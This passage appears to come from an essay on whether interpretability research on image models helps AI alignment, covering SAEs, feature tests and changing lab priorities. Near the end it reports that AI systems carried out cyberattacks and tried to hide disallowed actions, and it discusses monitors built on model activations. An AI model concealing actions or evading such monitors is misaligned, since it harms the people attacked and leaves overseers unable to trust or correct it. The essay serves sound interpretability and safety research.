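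A stricter comparison would train both architectures from scratch several times, with the same method of combining positions at the end. Two networks of the same architecture can differ because they started from different random weights, and so can two SAEs trained on one network. A difference between convolutional networks and transformers would count as an effect of architecture only if it were larger than both of these differences. Repeating the transformer's training with 16- and 32-pixel patches would separate the effect of patch size from that of attention.

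## Whether interpreting image models helps alignment research

Researchers disagree about whether studying image models helps alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Several of the main arguments appeared in March 2024 in the comments under Joseph's announcement of the Prisma library, and later work has made it possible to check some of them.

### The argument from multimodal systems

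Joseph wrote the announcement shortly after companies released Sora, a video generator, and Gemini and Claude 3, assistants that accept images as well as text. Joseph argued that artificial general intelligence will also handle several kinds of data, so developing interpretability research outside language is crucial for safety.

This conclusion also assumes that methods developed on language models won't be enough. Joseph's own answer to this was "yes and no". Many techniques transfer cleanly because both kinds of model are transformers. But induction heads in language models find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Image patches have no "earlier" or "later", so induction heads would have to work differently in image models, if they exist there at all. Image patches are also more ambiguous than words. A yellow patch on a goldfinch could stand for "yellow",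 "wing", "goldfinch", "bird" or "animal".

Joseph was right that leading systems would be multimodal, but the premise about methods has held up less well. Researchers adapted SAEs, activation patching and transcoders to image models, and some of the hardest remaining problems, such as explaining why attention heads attend where they do, also affect language models.

The case for interpreting image models is strongest for the image encoder inside an assistant. Yang and colleagues suspected, for example, that Gemma 3 miscounted the fingers on a six-fingered hand because its encoder had lost one of the fingers. Rudman reports a related failure in models that combine images and text, whose encoders represent geometrically dissimilar shapes in almost the same way. These models had near-zero accuracy at counting the sides of abstract shapes. Studying only the language model would not explain how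 the encoder lost this information.

These are failures of perception, but alignment researchers worry mainly about what a system is trying to do. In an assistant like Gemma, the language model chooses the words, so interpreting the image encoder could show that the assistant misread a picture, but probably not that it meant to deceive someone.

### The fusion comparison

One commenter thought that studying several kinds of model was a reasonable way to diversify research, but objected to calling it crucial. The commenter argued that mechanistic interpretability had not yet done anything useful in any domain, and that researchers should first show it can work somewhere. The commenter compared this to fusion power, saying that many countries will eventually need fusion plants, but the main obstacle is getting fusion to work at all, not building plants outside the United States. The commenter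 also saw little reason to expect that methods good enough for language would fail on images.

Joseph mostly agreed and said the criticism might change how the project was presented. Another commenter defended understanding as a goal in itself and claimed that interpretability had already explained in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt. Others doubted that claim, and one said that even induction heads, a large part of the proposed explanation, were still confusing. In a further reply, a commenter argued that if the field hopes to detect or remove misalignment in powerful systems, its methods should already beat existing alternatives on roughly similar problems, at least in test beds.

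Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks mechanistic interpretability probably has to achieve very ambitious goals to be useful. Greenblatt would bet against modest improvements to SAEs producing short, understandable explanations that recover more than 75% of a model's training compute. To measure this, researchers replace a model's components with the explanations and estimate how much compute it would take to train an ordinary model that performs equally well. If half the original compute would be enough, the explanations recover 50%. An accurate SAE reconstruction doesn't count, because it can copy an activation that nobody understands. The fact that CLIP loses little accuracy when an SAE is inserted is therefore not evidence that researchers could meet this standard.

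In the online discussion *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, one participant argued that a promising research direction can be worthwhile without a detailed theory of how it will help, though having some way to test it against reality is better.

Some image results since 2024 meet the practical standard. In content filtering, Lei and Yao suppressed features in SDXL and prevented far more nudity than UCE, which edits the model's weights. But the SAE defence against typographic attacks was only about as good as a simpler method, and optimized prompts could often recover objects that SAE-based methods had removed. These were all research experiments, so they don't show how well such filters would work in a product that people are trying to misuse.

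The classifier that treats graffiti as evidence of a freight car is closer to an alignment problem, because a high accuracy score would not reveal the shortcut. A misaligned system could similarly learn a goal that fits its training but differs from what its developers wanted. The comparison is limited because Kim and colleagues already knew of the shortcut when they removed it, and a classifier doesn't try to hide its shortcuts from its testers.

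### Small models with known answers

Another commenter supported image work because it might reveal general lessons that are harder to find in text. Impressive image generators can be much smaller than language models of comparable ability. Stable Diffusion, for example, was tiny by language-model standards, and the autoencoder that compresses its images was even smaller.

Researchers also know the correct output for some image models. An image autoencoder should reproduce its input. A neural radiance field (NeRF) is a network that stores a single three-dimensional scene, so a researcher can build a scene in modelling software, train the network on pictures of it, and compare its outputs with the original. It is harder to tell whether small differences in a language model's probabilities are correct, because nobody knows the ideal probability of every possible next word. The supporter acknowledged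 that text autoencoders exist too, but thought images offered more models that were both realistic and easy to check.

Image generators have lost some of the advantage of being smaller than language models. FLUX.1 has three times as many parameters as Gemma 3 4B. Image encoders still take little compute to study, but the dense SAEs for CLIP show that a small model doesn't necessarily have a short explanation.

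Knowing the right answer in advance has proved more useful, though mostly for inputs rather than outputs. With drawn curves and a simulated sun, researchers could compare a feature with a quantity they controlled. Much of the recent work has studied CLIP, DINO and diffusion models instead of the autoencoders and scene networks that the supporter recommended, so it does little to test the hope that researchers could almost fully understand one of those simpler models and apply the lessons to language models.

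### Concepts without names

The same supporter suspected that language models look easier to understand than they are. Researchers often choose a concept that already has a name, such as the indirect object of a sentence, and search for the circuit that identifies it. They also tend to call an SAE feature interpretable when it matches a familiar idea. The supporter used the invented word "frobnoloid" for a concept that is useful to a model but has no human name. Image models probably have more such concepts, because people can recognize much more in a picture than they can describe.

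Joseph suggested that language may be the special case, because people have already divided the world into words and so done some of the sorting before a language model is trained on any text. Future AI systems might use sensors for things people can't perceive, as bees see ultraviolet light and turtles navigate by magnetic fields. Joseph expected DINO, which learns without captions, to be less biased by human categories than CLIP but possibly harder to interpret. Joseph described these ideas as intuitions that still needed to be formalized.

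Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) developed tests that could help check them. The researchers extract features from vision models with SAEs and ask people to predict where a feature will be active in a new image and to describe what it represents. They score the answers relative to chance to compare different models on one scale. A feature that people can locate reliably but can't describe would be a good candidate for a frobnoloid. However, supporting the claim that images contain more such concepts would also require a comparable test on language models.

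Without the masking test, researchers could have labelled DINOv2's "Elsewhere" features "background" and mistaken an unfamiliar kind of feature for a familiar one. Language-model features can be mislabelled in the same way, so researchers in both fields have reason to test labels by intervention. This example doesn't show that the problem is worse in image models.

### Ideas returning to language

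If image models make general lessons easier to find, some of those lessons should reach language-model research. Some did before 2023, as the study of features, circuits and polysemantic neurons moved from InceptionV1 to transformers. Since then, methods have mostly moved from language models to image models. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2025) has two main subjects, the adaptation of language-model methods and the differences between multimodal models and language models.

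Vision and language researchers seem to have discovered the same problem with transformers separately. In September 2023, Darcet and colleagues proposed registers for vision transformers, and *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, by Xiao and colleagues, described language models whose attention heads put much of their attention on the first few tokens, even when those tokens carry little meaning. Both groups found that adding spare tokens during training could help.

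Curved representations have a similar history. In *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, Engels and colleagues (2024) found that language models represent the days of the week in a circle. This was two years before Fel and colleagues described InceptionV1's curve detectors as parts of a continuous loop, so language researchers didn't need the image result to discover such shapes. But images allow a more detailed test than the seven days of the week, because a researcher can draw a curve at any angle and check whether the representation changes smoothly with the angle.

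Fel and colleagues used DINOv2 to challenge the linear representation hypothesis, and their challenge is a stronger candidate for informing work on language models. They draw on Gärdenfors's theory of conceptual spaces, which treats concepts as regions of a space instead of single directions. A convincing alternative to the linear hypothesis would also matter for language-model SAEs, but researchers would have to test it on language models separately.

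### The retreat from full explanation

At the time of the 2024 exchange, many researchers hoped to reverse-engineer whole models. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called working out how models think and operate "a task of overriding importance". Two leading teams have since become less ambitious about how completely they can understand models.

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that classifiers using SAE features were worse than ordinary probes at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts. The team also gave SAE research a lower priority. Olson and colleagues later found a partly similar pattern when they tested CLIP on deliberately difficult photographs. An SAE can still help researchers discover a problem they hadn't thought to look for, but these results weaken the case for using one to detect a problem they can already label.

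That December, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that the DeepMind team had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems that directly affect whether advanced AI goes well. The team chooses problems where interpretability researchers have an advantage and measures progress empirically. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda explains that it uses proxy tasks, which are testable problems on current models that stand in for important safety problems. This approach is close to the practical standard from the 2024 comments. It allows work on image models, but a catalogue of features would be hard to justify without a task that depends on it.

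Anthropic's team has made a similar change and now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, according to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who read only what a model writes may miss misbehaviour. Claude and other systems have also carried out cyberattacks on real targets and tried to hide disallowed actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking". Complete explanations have proved difficult, but tools that translate activations into text already support some of Anthropic's monitors. The team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

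These priorities leave little direct role for image classifiers and generators, which don't write out their reasoning or carry out cyberattacks. Images matter more as inputs to assistants. Suppose a monitor has been trained to detect a harmful request from a language model's activations on text. Testing whether it still works when the same request appears in a photograph of a sign would take little work and be clearly useful for safety. It would also require understanding how written words in pictures reach the language model.

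Image researchers can also argue that their models are an easy place to test tools that others will use on language models. Some failures are easier to see in images. When SAeUron changed features too strongly, people could see grey patches, whereas similar damage to a language model might produce fluent text with subtle mistakes. Image experiments can therefore expose a flawed steering method early. But methods that work on images still have to be tested on language models, and testing on images first could rule out some that would have worked on text. Researchers could check how well image results predict language results by ranking several methods on matched image and language tasks and comparing the rankings.

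### Who funds and employs image researchers

The value of image work for alignment also depends on what its researchers would otherwise be doing. Despite Prisma's links to MATS, most of the funders that Joseph thanked in 2024 were not safety organizations. They included Canada's research council for science and engineering, the research organization CIFAR, the Bank of Montreal and the technology community South Park Commons. Canadian public computing services and NVIDIA provided computing power.

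Employers' motives also vary. After moving to Meta, Joseph wrote in *Bridging the VLM and mech interp communities for multimodal interpretability* (2024) of being "pretty bearish" on prioritizing language models over other kinds. Colin and colleagues, like many of the researchers who studied DINOv2, work at universities and research institutes. Goodfire's *painting with concepts* presents an SAE for SDXL Turbo as a creative tool for painting with the model's features, but the company also considers new interpretability techniques essential for understanding superintelligent systems. By contrast, Anthropic's *Research* page describes its interpretability team as studying large language models.

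This is a small sample, but it suggests that much image work uses money and researchers that would not otherwise go to language-model safety. Even a modest benefit to alignment is then welcome, because the work takes little away from safety research. The fusion objection matters more for safety funders and for programmes such as MATS, which could give a place or grant to someone building monitors for language models instead. For them, testing how assistants process images is easier to justify than another general catalogue of visual features.
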